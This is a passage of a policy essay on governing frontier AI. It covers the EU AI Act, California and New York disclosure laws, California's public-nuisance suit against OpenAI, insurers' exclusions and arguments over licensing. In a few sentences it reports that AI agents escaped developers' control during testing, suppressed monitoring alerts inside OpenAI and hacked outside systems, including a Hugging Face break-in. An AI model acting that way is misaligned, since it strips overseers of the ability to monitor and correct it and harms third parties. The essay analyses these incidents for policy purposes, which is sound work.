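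Other parts of the Act have been easier to postpone. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending, by up to 16 months because the technical standards were not ready. Spain's regulators had an equally practical reason for lowering their reserve ceiling. Still, changing the Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, which is far harder to get than a company board's approval.

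### Disclosure and investigation

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. California allows 15 days for most reports, and New York allows 72 hours. A company must follow its published plan, but it writes the plan and can change it. The laws did not stop Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause. Chile's 2006 law had the same gap, because it let each president choose the savings target.

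The penalties are also small. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, whereas a fine of 3% of yearly sales would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales. The federal government may remove the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI rules it considers too burdensome.

AI has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board. METR could investigate the July break-in only because OpenAI gave it access. Anthropic has written stricter terms for its outside reviewers. They cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they receive a nearly complete version of its risk report. They can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release. Such a review is required only when the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information or, since April 2026, when a trust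 that helps oversee the company asks for one.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can legally demand documents from OpenAI, but he says he has not received what he asked for. His lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it then answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports.

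If the figure of 80 is right, AI companies seem to have plenty of the kind of small failures that aviation investigators learn from. Investigators would need to see more than one company's records. In August, for example, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system after an independent testing firm set up a test wrongly. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient, and calls for compulsory incident reporting and a power to investigate. These may be the easiest of the missing pieces to add, because investigators can start work without an agreed estimate of the risk.

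### California's lawsuit and the insurers

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He claims that its practices are a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers the public at large (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI replies that every major AI company faces the same problem.

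The claim avoids two of liability's usual weaknesses. The state can sue over a danger without waiting for victims to prove their injuries, and a company that has to surrender its profits loses more as the practice becomes more profitable. But the suit came four months after the break-in, and OpenAI can keep developing models unless a judge orders otherwise.

Lawsuits can also discourage openness. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own October report that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts. A company that expects to see its safety research in court may publish less of it. American aviation law addresses this by barring the use of the safety board's reports in lawsuits for damages. A law on AI incidents could do the same while still letting courts consider the underlying facts.

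Insurers have started to limit their cover for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims over generative AI from ordinary business cover. Insurers who refused to cover asbestos workers in 1918 were also reacting to a danger they could not price. But refusing cover restrains a company only if it must be insured to operate, as nuclear operators must. AI developers do not have to be insured, so a company without cover can keep operating, and its victims can recover only what it can pay.

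| AI institution | Trigger | If nobody acts | Who judges | How someone can weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Ability thresholds | Work continues until the company declares a threshold crossed | The company | The company rewrites the policy |
| American pre-release review | Unpublished | The model goes on sale | Officials under the president | The president changes course |
| EU AI Act | Computing power used in training | Duties apply, and the model stays on sale | The Commission | New legislation, or a narrow reading of the law |
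| California and New York laws | Computing power and company size | The company publishes a plan and reports incidents | The company writes the plan; the state enforces it | The company changes its plan; federal law overrides the state's |
| Liability | Harm or danger, then a lawsuit | The company keeps operating | A court | Congress limits claims |

None of these requires a developer to show an independent judge that it meets a published standard before it trains or releases a dangerous model. Nobody has yet combined the EU's rules, which are the best protected, with companies' triggers, which are the closest to the danger.

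### Why AI is harder than copper or medicine

Chile could measure the price of copper, and a drug trial counts how many patients recover, but AI has no agreed measure of risk. Much therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence on a model fits any yearly chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 3%. A law requiring the developer to show that the risk is below 0.5% would block the model, while a law requiring the government to show that the risk is above 2% would allow it. Karnofsky expects AI to remain in this "grey zone" for a long time. Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months after it tightened its protections against weapons-making.

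The gap is harder to close when new models appear quickly. If a careful trial takes nine months and a new model appears every three, its results apply to a model three generations old. A regulator could require each new model to stay within limits already tested on an older one, and allow exceptions only after new tests. This would slow the most capable models but few others.

Rivalry between countries weakens every rule in the table, since a national law binds only companies that operate or sell in that country. RANE warns that American limits could let Chinese developers win. The Montreal Protocol addressed a similar problem by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. An AI agreement could restrict trade in advanced chips in the same way, though computer code would be much harder to stop at a border than CFCs.

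Institutions that start work only after the event can't deal with irreversible harm. After human extinction, there would be no one to compensate in court or to investigate the causes. For such dangers, society has to rely on limits during development and approval before release, when the evidence about risk is weakest. Investigating smaller incidents still helps, because it may reveal the causes of a larger one in time to prevent it.

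### The case against binding rules now

AEI's *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy* argues that good standards come from engineers' experience, and that a licensing system would become a barrier that protects established companies. This is plausible because a company with sales of $20 billion can easily pay for a $20 million review, while a start-up with $10 million in the bank can't. California's law reduces the problem by placing its heaviest duties on the largest developers, but small companies may be able to build dangerous models as the cost of computing falls.

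Anthropic's experience supports the worry that rules can lock in mistakes. Karnofsky thinks the company's old policy may have drawn its security staff towards a few specific measures, such as limiting how fast data could leave its computers, at the expense of less glamorous repairs. Anthropic could correct this by rewriting the policy, but if a legislature had put the same measures into law in 2023, companies might still have to follow them.

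This is a strong argument against writing technical details into a statute. It is weaker against a law that requires developers to make a case for safety, gives an independent reviewer the power to refuse approval, and lets experts update the standard on a fixed schedule, as the Montreal Protocol does. Such a law could still favour large companies, and its reviewers could still be wrong.

American companies did not have a free market in June 2026, although critics of licensing also tend to compare licensing with one. The government blocked or limited the newest models of two leading developers within about two weeks, without publishing a standard for either to meet. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. A law would have constrained officials as well as companies, and Anthropic would have known what it had to show to get Fable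 5 back on sale.
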